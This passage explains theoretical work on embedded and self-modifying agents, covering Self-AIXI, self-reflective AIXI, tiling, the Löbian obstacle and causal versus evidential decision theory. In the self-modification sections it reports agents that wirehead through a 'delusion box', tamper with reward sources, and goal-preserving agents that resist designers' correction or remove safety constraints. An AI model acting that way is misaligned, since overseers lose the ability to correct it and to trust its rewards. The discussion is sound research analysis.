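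The other assumption, which Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy", concerns actions the agent doesn't take. It requires that, on average, the policy's shortfall from the best attainable value be only slightly larger after the worst possible next action than after the action the policy takes. With a discount factor of 0.95, the shortfall must be less than about 5 per cent larger. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in some exotic cases, but Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown it for any combination of policies and environments.

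*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) objects that this condition "essentially assumes the conclusion", and shows how it can fail with an example called Sink or Swim. An agent on an island would like to reach another island, but would much rather stay than drown. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying 0.5 and drowning 0. An agent that plans ahead as AIXI does jumps in, because it assumes it will then make the best choice. Self-AIXI instead predicts what it would do in the water. If it gives itself only a 40 per cent chance of swimming, jumping has an expected value of 0.4, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum.

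### Choosing without relying on later choices

Wyeth still prefers to plan one step ahead, because an embedded agent may not control all its later actions. In one of his examples, a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. If the robot runs AIXI, it can learn from its record that its actions in those rooms have bad results. But AIXI plans its future actions instead of predicting them, so the robot keeps going back into the rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

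Wyeth therefore combines joint AIXI's single distribution, Self-AIXI's one-step choice and a reflective oracle in an agent he calls self-reflective AIXI. It chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\,\sum_{i \ge t} \gamma_i r_i \;\middle|\; ha\right]$$

where $\xi$ is the reflective version of the universal distribution over actions and percepts together, $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, and $\gamma_i$ is its discount weight. The expectation covers the agent's later actions as well as the percepts. Suppose that crossing a radioactive room is worth 1 if the robot behaves as intended and 0 if it doesn't, and that a detour is worth 0.8. If the robot has misbehaved on 70 per cent of its visits, the agent learns to value the room at about 0.3 and takes the detour.

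The agent needs experience of an action to value it correctly. So that the agent's estimates converge to the true values, Wyeth assumes that interference with its actions follows a rule computable with the oracle and always leaves every action some fixed chance of occurring. The agent can't compensate for every kind of interference. If a fault always swaps two actions, the agent keeps selecting the one it wants carried out, and the other happens instead.

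Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment, whereas self-reflective AIXI has a single distribution for both. Wyeth shows that with a reflective oracle, the probabilities that the two approaches give to any history differ by at most a constant factor, so the choice between them matters little. An agent that starts with either kind of beliefs can learn whether its actions and its environment are connected.

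He also tried to prove that self-reflective AIXI does nearly as well as an agent that plans ahead, provided that it trusts itself, meaning that it is almost certain both of the true environment and that it will keep choosing by the same rule. Wyeth has since added a note that the theorem is broken, because the agent can underestimate actions it doesn't take.

Sink or Swim shows what can go wrong. Suppose the agent gives 99.9 per cent of its weight to the true hypothesis, that it will stay on the island but would swim if it were ever in the water. It gives the remaining 0.1 per cent to the hypothesis that it will jump in, sink and drown. To estimate the value of jumping, it has to condition on having jumped. The true hypothesis gives jumping probability zero, so all the weight moves to the other hypothesis. The agent therefore stays on the island, as it had predicted, and trusting itself more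 wouldn't change its decision. Wyeth doesn't think the theorem is true as stated, but he suggests that specially chosen "cooperative" oracles might repair it.

### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues developed a general theory of such agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025), emphasizing what happens when several of them meet. Their embedded Bayesian agents have beliefs about universes. A universe specifies how the agent and everything around it behave, including any other agents and how they learn. The agents update these beliefs on their own actions and percepts, then choose actions either by planning ahead or by gradually improving on the policy they predict for themselves.

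An embedded Bayesian agent's beliefs about itself and about others are linked, so its own choice can be evidence about what a similar agent will do. Suppose two copies of an AI agent play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Under classical game theory, each copy should defect. An embedded Bayesian agent that expects its copy to make the same choice with probability $q$ expects $3q$ from cooperating and $4 - 3q$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $q$ is greater than two thirds.

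Meulemans and colleagues argue that any agent with a simplicity-based prior has some reason to expect such similarities. A universe with two agents that run the same 1,000-bit program has a description about 1,000 bits shorter than a universe with two unrelated programs of that length, so the prior gives it about $2^{1000}$ times the weight of any one universe with unrelated programs. But there are vastly more ways for two programs to differ than to match, so an agent shouldn't be sure that the others resemble it. Meulemans and colleagues do prove that under a universal prior, knowing an agent's policy always gives some information about its environment.

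Two kinds of equilibrium replace Nash equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices relate to other agents' choices. In an embedded equilibrium, each policy is best given the similarities that actually exist between the agents. The main result for several agents is that embedded Bayesian agents converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Convergence to an embedded equilibrium requires further conditions.

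The distinction matters because experience corrects beliefs only about what actually happens. Suppose two copies of an agent each believe the other will defect whatever they do themselves. Both defect, and nothing they observe contradicts this belief. Each does the best it can by its own beliefs, but both would have got more if they had recognised their similarity and cooperated.

To supply the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues construct a predictor called the Reflective Universal Inductor, which can assign probabilities in universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. They prove that it exists and present it as an alternative to reflective oracles.

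### Ranking beliefs and ranking programs

These theories describe an agent that makes choices, and they support general theorems about what it will learn and how it will behave towards others. Orseau and Ring's equation has produced few such results. The drawback of the belief-based definition is that an agent can satisfy it and still do badly. In Sink or Swim, the agent that stays on the island is optimal by its own beliefs. A designer who knows the agent would swim and ranks programs by the whole-environment criterion would prefer a program that jumps, which is worth 1 instead of 0.5.

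The belief-based approach also depends on a designer, who has to choose the agent's prior. Since experience doesn't correct beliefs about actions the agent avoids, the designer may have to build in confidence about those actions. Wyeth finds it clumsy to do this by adjusting the weights of hypotheses and would rather build in knowledge as logical statements.

These agents have unlimited computing power, which limits how far theorems about them apply to real machines. Under the whole-environment criterion, a program gains value by using a calculator or scratchpad well, but an agent that can work out anything instantly has no use for either. Wyeth admits the risk of constructing a "theory of nothing", since every agent inside a universe with limited computation must itself be limited. Theorists could study what happens as computing power grows, but he warns that the result might depend on how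 fast the agent's power grows relative to its environment's.

Wyeth doesn't accept every objection based on the resources and side effects of computing. He thinks Soares's Heating Up game is a poor example, because a practical approximation of AIXI that controlled which computations its hardware ran would learn from experience that some of them produce heat. He considers the case harder when the heat makes the hardware carry out actions the agent didn't intend. He also grants that a complete theory of embedded agents with limited computing power would have to describe something like the best program for a given physical machine, which bounded optimality and the whole-environment criterion try to define.

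These models also leave out most kinds of damage to the agent. Self-reflective AIXI can learn that radiation will make it act strangely, because strange actions appear in its history. But it always has its complete and correct history, and it calculates its beliefs from that history without error. The models therefore can't include Orseau and Ring's environment that deletes and falsifies an agent's memories.

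## Whether the criterion can guide self-modification

The whole-environment criterion applies unchanged to programs that rewrite themselves. In the shield example, program C spent its first step turning itself into program B, and C's value included everything that B went on to do. A designer who could calculate such values would need nothing else to judge a self-modifying program.

A running program may face the same choice as its designer, because it can install a successor. Fallenstein and Soares argue that Orseau and Ring's equation also represents the goal of a self-improving agent choosing its next version. But this agent must compare successors using its own utility function, which may differ from the designer's, and its own reasoning about a program that may be more capable than it is.

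### Agents that can change their own code

Orseau and Ring were studying self-modifying agents in 2011, a year before they published the equation. These agents resemble AIXI, except that some of their actions determine which code runs next. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) adds a "delusion box", which lets an agent replace its own percepts with any others it chooses, and allows the environment to read and overwrite the agent's code. The paper compares agents that seek reward, pursue a fixed goal, try to predict their percepts, or seek knowledge.

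Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved completely as expected. A reward-seeking agent can use the box to show itself the highest possible reward at every step. After that, it can lose reward only if something changes its code. Ring and Orseau found that, under reasonable circumstances, this agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to keep its code intact. The knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the box, because it learns nothing from percepts it chose itself.

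A designer whose utility function depends on the state of the world would rank the deluded agent low. But the whole-environment criterion does not forbid a change of goals, since no program has to contain the designer's utility function. A program might calculate that a fixed routine with no goals will do everything the designer wants from now on, and replace itself with that routine. This program would satisfy the criterion if the results were good enough. An agent that judges its own successors has access only to the utility function in its memory, and its decision depends on how it applies that function.

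### Which utility function judges the successor

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because a future self that shares a goal is more likely to achieve it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned this argument into theorems and looked for cases where it fails.

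In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. The agent can make any such change at any time. This exaggerates what a real machine could do, but an agent that refrains from harmful changes under these conditions would also refrain if it had fewer opportunities.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards between 0 and 1. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always equals 1. Whether it types the command depends on how it calculates expected utility:

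- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but predicts the future as if its present policy would go on choosing its actions, whatever changes it makes.
- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts that the new policy will choose its later actions.

For a realistic agent, the value of taking action $a$ and installing policy $\pi'$ after history $h$ is, in simplified notation,

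$$Q(h, a, \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{e}\big[\,u(hae) + \gamma\, V(\pi', hae)\,\big]$$

Here $e$ is the next percept, $u$ is the current utility function and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The last term is the value, still measured by $u$, of letting $\pi'$ take over. Everitt and colleagues note that Orseau and Ring's 2011 work used equivalent value functions.

Suppose serious play earns the chess agent 0.6 per step, careless play earns 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent whose utility function always equals 1 has no reason to play seriously, so assume it plays carelessly after the change. The table shows the total utility each kind of agent would expect.

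| Agent | Keeps its utility function | Changes it to "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds in general. For a hedonistic agent, adopting a utility function that is permanently at its maximum is always optimal. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changes in itself, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy only ever installs policies whose actions are equally good by its original utility function. The agent gives every percept some probability, so installing a successor that would choose a worse action after even one percept has a lower expected value than keeping the present policy. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as installing faster code that behaves in the same way.

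Hibbard had reached a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but his agent modifies itself only if doing so strictly increases expected utility. Everitt and colleagues point out that an ignorant agent with the same rule would also not modify itself. Their theorem holds however the agent breaks ties. It covers only the situations that the agent reaches, so a successor could still contain bad instructions for situations that never arise. It also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program that sends the rewards.

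An agent that preserves its goals also preserves any mistakes in them. If its first utility function is wrong, a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want, the agent may modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove its tendency to explore, because exploring usually lowers expected utility by its present beliefs. The whole-environment criterion can favor the opposite choice in each case. Measured by the designer's utility function, a program that accepts correction may be worth more than one that protects a mistake. An agent could therefore apply the criterion's formula correctly to its own rewrites and still reject the successor that its designer would choose.

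The realistic agent also knows the exact value of every successor. An agent with limited computing power cannot calculate everything a more capable successor will do, so it needs a general argument that the successor will choose well.

### Approving a rewrite by proof

Fallenstein and Soares studied agents that approve a rewrite only if they find a formal proof that it is safe. Formal logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, though they admit it is not a good one for reasoning about the physical world. They expect self-improving systems to use formal logic whenever those systems need very high confidence in some property of a future version.

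In the model, the agent makes one observation $o$ and takes one action $a$ in its whole life. The action includes both what the agent does in the world and the internal state it leaves behind, so installing a new program and leaving the code unchanged are actions like any other. A function $EU(o,a)$, with values between 0 and 1, gives the expected utility of each action after each observation. This function contains essentially everything the agent assumes about its environment. The agent needs only the function's definition, which lets it prove statements about the function's values without having to calculate them.

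The agent has a fallback policy $\pi_{fb}$, which gives a default action for every observation. The default can be as cautious as "do nothing". A second component, the suggester, is an intelligent program that looks for something better, and the design does not require anyone to trust it fully. The suggester must accompany each suggested action with a proof, in some formal theory $T$, of the target theorem

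$$EU(o,a) \;\ge\; EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o))$$

The theorem states that the suggested action is at least as good as the default. A verifier checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent takes the suggested action; otherwise it takes the default. The theory $T$ could be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Anyone who believes that everything $T$ proves is true can conclude that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy.

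Now let the suggested action install a successor with the same design, which will make its own observation and choose its own action. The successor may have a different suggester, a different fallback policy and a different theory, $T'$. Fallenstein and Soares show that the target theorem follows if $T$ proves three things:

1. The action really installs the successor, so its expected utility is the average of what the successor achieves over everything it might observe. The average includes a term for the possibility that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down and the successor never gets to choose in the normal way.
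2. If the successor always used its own fallback policy, the result would be at least as good as the present agent's default.
3. After every observation, the successor's actual choice is at least as good as its fallback action.

For example, suppose the present default is worth 0.50. After the rewrite, the boundary breaks down with probability 0.1, an outcome worth 0.2. With probability 0.5 the successor makes an observation after which its fallback action is worth 0.6, and with probability 0.4 it makes a different one after which the fallback is worth 0.5. The average is 0.02 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.52, so the second condition holds. If the third also holds, the rewrite is worth at least 0.52, and the agent can approve it without knowing which actions the successor will take.

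The first two conditions concern the environment. The third should follow from the successor's design. The successor either takes its fallback action, in which case the two are equally good, or takes an action for which its verifier has accepted a proof in $T'$. The agent can confirm this by reading the successor's source code. But to complete the argument, it also has to get from "the successor has a proof that this action is at least as good" to "this action is at least as good". It therefore needs $T$ to prove

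$$\Box_{T'}\,\varphi \;\rightarrow\; \varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the statement about the action and $\Box_{T'}\,\varphi$ means "$T'$ proves $\varphi$". The people who built the first agent took the same step informally when they trusted $T$. Fallenstein and Soares would like the agent to be able to justify its successor with the argument that justified the agent itself.

### Too much trust and too little

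The obvious choice, letting the successor keep the same theory so that $T' = T$, requires $T$ to be inconsistent. $T$ would have to prove that whatever $T$ proves is true. When $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", this means that $T$ proves "if $T$ proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since $T$ also proves that 0 does not equal 1, it would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind can do this only if it is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so the verifier would accept a proof in favour of any action, however harmful.

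A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows more precisely what goes wrong. By this theorem, if $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$", then $T$ already proves $\varphi$. The agent needs $T$ to prove, for every action its successor might take, that if $T$ proves the action is at least as good as the successor's fallback action, then it is. $T$ would therefore prove that every possible action is at least as good as the fallback, and so that the new fallback policy is the worst there is.

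An agent can also go wrong by trusting its successor too much, even when no formal logic is involved. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this with the procrastination paradox. An agent's goal is to press a button, and it does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that it will press it eventually. Either way it will press the button, so it can safely wait. But it reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button.

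A designer outside the environment would not make this mistake. If utility is 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 otherwise, a program that always waits is worth 0 and one that presses immediately is worth 1. The agent's reasoning fails because each version relies on a later one to press the button, so none ever presses it.

Suppose instead that both the agent and its successor use ZFC, which mathematicians generally assume to be consistent. ZFC does not prove that everything it proves is true, so the argument for the third condition fails. The agent cannot use that argument to approve such a successor, even if the rewrite is obviously safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in 2013. One advantage of the obstacle is that the agent in the button example cannot prove that waiting is as good as pressing, so it takes its default action and presses the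 button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution must permit safe rewrites without reintroducing the procrastination paradox.

### Gödel machines and tested rewrites

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself when it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial, has almost the same design. Its fallback policy is to remain a Gödel machine. It runs into the Löbian obstacle when it considers a new version that checks proofs in the same theory, because it cannot prove that the theory is consistent. It could still approve versions with weaker theories, but its reasoning would get weaker with every rewrite.

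The fallback policy causes a further difficulty. To approve a rewrite, the machine must prove that rewriting is better than carrying on as it is. But it cannot prove that its own theory is consistent, so it cannot rule out that its future self will accept a proof that rests on a contradiction. Such a proof could support any policy, including, by luck, the best one. The machine therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying the same.

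Developers of practical self-improving systems test rewrites instead of proving that they are safe. Some coding agents edit their own code and produce a branching tree of modified versions. The methods for growing these trees favour versions that score well on software engineering benchmarks, on the assumption that these versions will also lead to good later modifications. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between a version's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement. They draw on the biological concept of a clade, an ancestor and all its descendants.

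The whole-environment criterion also counts what a program's descendants achieve, whereas a test of program C's first step alone would have rejected C. Longer tests can estimate the value of descendants without meeting the Löbian obstacle, but they cover only the tasks and number of generations tried, and they cannot rule out a rare disaster. Fallenstein and Soares turned to proofs for the assurance that tests cannot give.

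### Successors with different theories

An agent can trust its successor's proofs without contradiction if the successor uses a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and let each theory $T_{n+1}$ consist of $T_n$ plus the assumption that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_7$ can then approve a successor that uses $T_6$, which can approve one that uses $T_5$, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent has reached $T_0$ and can't justify another in this way. Starting from a higher-numbered theory allows more rewrites, but still only finitely many.

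Fallenstein constructed an infinite sequence of theories, all of which prove only true statements, such that each theory $T_n$ can trust the next one, $T_{n+1}$. Because the indices go up instead of down, an agent can approve rewrites indefinitely. However, the trust covers only statements of the form "for every number $\ell$, $\psi(\ell)$", where a computer can check $\psi$ for each particular $\ell$. One example, in a computable environment, is "for every $\ell$, the AI does not destroy the world in the first $\ell$ steps". If a statement of this kind is false, some finite check will reveal it.

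"The agent will eventually press the button" does not have this form. However long the agent has waited, it might still press the button later, so no finite check can refute the statement. The restricted kind of trust therefore does not support the agent's reason for waiting.

The value that Orseau and Ring assign to a program is a sum over infinitely many steps, and a comparison of two such sums does not look like a statement of the permitted form either. Fallenstein and Soares show that discounting makes it one. Let $EU(o,a,t)$ be the expected utility at step $t$ if the agent takes action $a$ now. The agent has to prove that the discounted sum for the suggested action is at least as high as the sum for the default. This is equivalent to the claim that, for all whole numbers $m$ and $n$,

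$$\sum_{t=0}^{m} \gamma_t\, EU(o,a,t) \;+\; \sum_{t=m+1}^{\infty} \gamma_t \;\;\ge\;\; \sum_{t=0}^{n} \gamma_t\, EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o),t)$$

The left side uses the suggested action's actual utility up to step $m$ and the maximum utility of 1 at every later step. The right side includes the default's utility only up to step $n$. This favours the suggested action, so the inequality can fail only if the action is worse. If it is worse, the inequality must fail for some $m$ and $n$, because the total weight of the remaining steps shrinks towards zero.

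Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the default earns 0.8 at every step, and the suggested action earns only 0.6. The first three steps have a total weight of 0.875. The left side is then 0.875 × 0.6 + 0.125 = 0.65 and the right side is 0.875 × 0.8 = 0.70, so a computer can determine from three steps that the suggested action is worse.

This method requires the utilities, the discount weights and the sum of the weights to be computable. If they are, an agent inside the environment can apply something close to Orseau and Ring's test to an endless series of rewrites. The agent checks only whether a successor is at least as good as the fallback policy, and does not look for the best successor. The result is also reliable only to the extent that the definition of $EU$ describes the environment correctly. Fallenstein and Soares call their solutions partial and consider the problem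 open.

### Designs that approve of themselves

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the general problem "tiling". An agent may build a similar or slightly better version of itself, which builds another in turn, much as tiles repeat across a floor. The problem, as LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* states it, is how the original agent can trust all the later ones to keep goals similar to its own. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines tiling more broadly, so that a set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. The paper defines trust in a similar way. An agent trusts another agent, or its own later self, if it would not prefer to modify that agent when given the chance.

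A property seldom tiles by itself. Suppose an agent keeps a rule against exceeding its budget because its planning method shows that the rule is useful. If the agent later replaces that method, it may drop the rule too. To show that the rule will last, one must therefore show that the planning method will last. For this reason, Demski and colleagues usually look for whole agent designs that tile.

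The whole-environment criterion does not require tiling, and it can favour a program like C that immediately turns itself into something else. But the designer must know what the program will become to reach that conclusion. Designers who cannot predict a program's successors in detail may want some assurance that particular properties will survive. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to join his research, Demski writes that if an AI system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its developers are in effect fighting it.

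Yudkowsky and Herreshoff added that any realistic account of trust must satisfy the Vingean principle. An agent must be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what the successor will do. If it could predict the successor's every action, it would gain little from a more capable successor. Demski argues that reflective oracles fail this requirement because they let a program look ahead to the output of any program, including itself.

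### Trust without proof

Löb's theorem applies to proofs, but in 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that it does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This suggested that agents that reason with probabilities might avoid the Löbian obstacle. However, Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system that Christiano and colleagues built for this purpose is still subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

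Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It relaxes a traditional test of rational belief, under which a person's probabilities are irrational if a bookmaker can offer them a set of bets that they would accept and that is certain to lose them money. A bookmaker who can calculate further than the person can always find such bets about mathematics. Logical induction therefore requires only that a reasoner not be easy to exploit, where "easy" depends on how long a description the bookmaker's strategy needs and how much computing it takes.

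Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a reasoner of this kind comes to trust its own later beliefs. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 90 per cent, then on that supposition it already gives the statement a probability of about 90 per cent or more. This resembles the step from "my successor has proved it" to "it is true", but the trust is approximate and develops only in the long run. It is also trust in beliefs, whereas an agent considering a rewrite has to trust its successor's choices. Demski reports a limited tiling result for a decision theory based on logical induction.

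*Understanding Trust* assumes more capable reasoners in order to study choices. Its agents are updateless, meaning they judge an action by how good it would have looked before they observed anything. Some of their actions modify their later behaviour, and each of these has a harmless counterpart that looks the same from outside. For instance, a robot might rewire itself with a soldering iron or only pretend to. Demski and colleagues also assume the environment is fair, meaning results depend on an agent's outward behaviour and not on how the agent produces it.

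Under this assumption, an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for every policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it. Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in a single calculation and never has to trust a later self.

They therefore prove a second kind of result for agents that choose each action separately. Suppose that a robot can rewire itself in the morning so that it is bound to recharge in the evening, and that it currently estimates recharging to be worth 0.7. It has a reason to rewire itself only if it expects its own evening choice to be worth less than that, say 0.6. The theorem requires the robot to know the rule by which it will choose, but the robot need not know which action it will take, so the theorem is consistent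 with the Vingean principle.

The robot still has to value its future choice at least as highly as the best option it could force on itself. Demski and colleagues concede that this is a strong assumption and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims that if the robot's estimate of that value falls short by a small amount, rewiring can look better by at most that amount, and that the shortfall can average out to zero as the agent learns. The original theorem also allows each modification to change only one later choice. Demski and colleagues expect that a limit like this will remain for agents that learn, since an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself in finite time.

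These theorems assume fairness, so they do not cover every environment to which the whole-environment criterion applies. Soares's Heating Up game is unfair in this sense because the heat from a program's computation affects the result. In such an environment, an agent may have good reason to rewrite itself even if its behaviour stays the same. Everitt and colleagues also exclude this case, because they assume that an agent's self-modifications do not affect what it perceives. A tiling theorem for an agent computed by its environment would have to allow changes that save time, energy or memory, while still protecting the properties that matter.

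In the discussion below *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski wrote that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling. He thinks that probabilistic results can be strong enough, and that it is better to prove safety properties of a whole system than to demand a proof for every action. He also wrote that he knew of nobody else from the earlier work on tiling who was still pursuing it, although his *Understanding Trust project update* (2026) reports that regular meetings on the subject had continued. *Abram Demski*, a profile published by the research mentoring programme MATS, presents a more recent version of his question. It involves two reasoners that use logical induction, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other representing progress in AI. Demski asks when one should trust the other.

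## What it means to suppose that the agent has a given policy

The whole-environment criterion compares worlds that start with different programs. Whatever leads programmers to write one program instead of another may also affect what happens after they install it. Anyone who asks what would follow from a different program therefore has to decide what else would be different, and this decision can reverse the ranking of the programs.

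### Setting the program or learning what it is

Suppose that a good world and a bad world are equally likely. A project is worth 10 in the good world and 0 in the bad one, whichever program it runs. The designer can install a careful program, which subtracts 1 from that value, or a careless one, which subtracts nothing. Designers write careful programs with probability 0.9 in the good world and 0.1 in the bad world. This might happen because generous funding leads to both careful code and successful projects, even though careful code doesn't help projects succeed.

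The designer can treat the installation as an intervention, which changes only the program and what the program affects. The good world then keeps its probability of 0.5, so the careful program is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 and the careless one is worth 5. Alternatively, the designer can condition on the program by asking what to expect on learning that it is careful. The good world then has probability 0.9, and the careful program is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. The designer would expect only 1 on learning that the program is careless.

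Each pair of numbers correctly predicts a different kind of data. In a survey of 1,000 such projects, half in good worlds, 450 of the 500 careful projects would be in good worlds. The careful projects would average 8 and the careless ones 1. If a coin toss assigned the programs instead, the careful projects would average 4 and the careless ones 5. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) connects these kinds of data with the two main theories of rational choice. Evidential decision theory values an action by the outcome the agent would expect on learning that it had taken that action, so it needs only a record of what similar agents did and what they got. Causal decision theory values an action by what it would cause, which calls for a randomised trial.

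Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, state the difference for an agent that is part of its environment. The environment has a hidden state $s$ that may influence both the agent's action $a$ and the percept $e$ that follows. The two theories predict the percept as follows:

$$P(e \mid a) = \sum_s P(e \mid s, a)\,P(s \mid a) \qquad\qquad P(e \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_s P(e \mid s, a)\,P(s)$$

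The evidential formula, on the left, uses the probability of the hidden state given the action. The causal formula, on the right, uses the probability of the state without conditioning on the action. The "do" marks an intervention. In the example, $s$ is the kind of world and $a$ is the choice of program.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the case for intervention with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and can't cause an infection, but people who pet kittens are more likely to be infected. So an evidential agent refuses to pet the kitten, while a causal agent pets it. Installing the careful program is like refusing to pet the kitten, because the designer gives up 1 for good news about a fact that the choice doesn't change.

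A defender of conditioning can reply that the designer usually knows more than the example assumes. If funding is the only link between careful code and good worlds, and the designer already knows the project's funding, she learns nothing more from her own choice. Both calculations then favour the careless program by 1. They also agree when the link is weak. If careful code has probability $q$ in the good world and $1-q$ in the bad one, conditioning favours the careful program only when $q$ is above 0.55.

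### The choice that ρ leaves open

When the designer is unsure of the environment, $\rho$ is a mixture of hypotheses. Let $w_\nu$ be the weight of hypothesis $\nu$ before anyone chooses a program, and let $V_\nu(\pi_1)$ be the value of the initial program if $\nu$ is true. The two ways of supposing that the program is $\pi_1$ give

$$V_{\mathrm{set}}(\pi_1) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, V_\nu(\pi_1) \qquad\qquad V_{\mathrm{learn}}(\pi_1) = \sum_\nu \frac{w_\nu\,\nu(\pi_1)}{\sum_\mu w_\mu\,\mu(\pi_1)}\, V_\nu(\pi_1)$$

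where $\nu(\pi_1)$ is the probability, according to $\nu$, that the world comes to contain this initial program. Joint AIXI reweights its hypotheses by its own actions in the same way.

The equation that defines space-time embedded intelligence is consistent with both formulas. It first uses $\rho$ in the factor $\rho(\pi_2 \mid \pi_1)$, the probability of the second state given the first. Here $\pi_1$ could be an input from outside the world or the first event in a world that also produced it. Orseau and Ring note that one can think of $\rho$ equally well as a single environment or as a mixture. But a mixture acts like a single environment only once we specify whether $\pi_1$ changes the mixture's weights.

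Their remarks about programmers support both answers. If the genuine choice is made by whoever sets the initial program, that choice looks like an intervention. But answering their question about which environments most probably generated a given set of bits requires the probabilities $\nu(\pi_1)$, which only the conditional formula uses.

The choice can affect the shield example too. Suppose the shield has a 5 per cent chance of working. If installing program B leaves this chance unchanged, B is worth about 0.179 and program A, which has no shield, about 0.182. Now suppose engineers install B with probability 0.9 when the shield works and 0.1 when it doesn't, because they usually test it first. Someone who learns that they installed B should raise the chance that the shield works to 32 per cent, which makes B worth about 0.26. But an engineer who hasn't tested the shield shouldn't use this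 higher value when choosing a program, because it depends on the tests that other engineers usually do.

The formulas differ only in their starting weights. Under each of them, everything that happens after the first step counts as ordinary evidence. For a learning agent, that evidence might eventually outweigh the difference, but the designer chooses the program before any of it comes in.

### A predictor that reads the program

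The choice between intervening and conditioning is best known from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take both a transparent box that holds \$1,000 and an opaque box, or only the opaque one. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time has put \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

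Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by reading the agent's installed program. A program that takes one box earns an average of 0.99 × \$1,000,000 = \$990,000. A program that takes both earns the \$1,000 plus a 1 per cent chance of the million, for an average of \$11,000. The designer gets the same figures by intervening on the program as by conditioning on it, because the program affects what goes into the box.

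A causal reasoner running inside the machine instead takes both boxes. By the time it chooses, the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, and its choice can't change that. If the box is full with probability $p$, taking one box is worth $p$ million dollars and taking both is worth \$1,000 more, whatever $p$ is. The causal reasoner leaves with \$11,000 on average. An evidential reasoner takes one box, because it expects to find the million if it does.

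The designer intervenes on the agent's policy, while the causal reasoner intervenes on its action. MacDermott and colleagues draw a causal diagram with separate nodes for the policy and the action, and arrows from the policy to both the action and the prediction. Setting the action cuts the arrow into it and leaves the prediction unchanged, whereas setting the policy changes both the action and the prediction.

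The timing of the prediction also matters. If the predictor studied the designer and filled the box before she installed anything, an intervention on the program comes too late to affect the prediction, so under intervention the program that takes both boxes is worth \$1,000 more. If the predictor is as reliable about designers as about programs, conditioning still favours the program that takes one. The designer now faces the same problem as the causal reasoner, and the whole-environment criterion doesn't specify whether she should intervene or condition.

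Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31 per cent of 931 respondents favoured taking both boxes and 21 per cent favoured taking one. *On Functional Decision Theory* defends the causal answer for a version in which both boxes are transparent. It argues that taking both is rational because it guarantees an extra \$1,000, even though most people who do so end up with much less than those who irrationally take one. This position is compatible with the designer's ranking, because if the environment rewards having a program that chooses irrationally, that program may be the best one to install.

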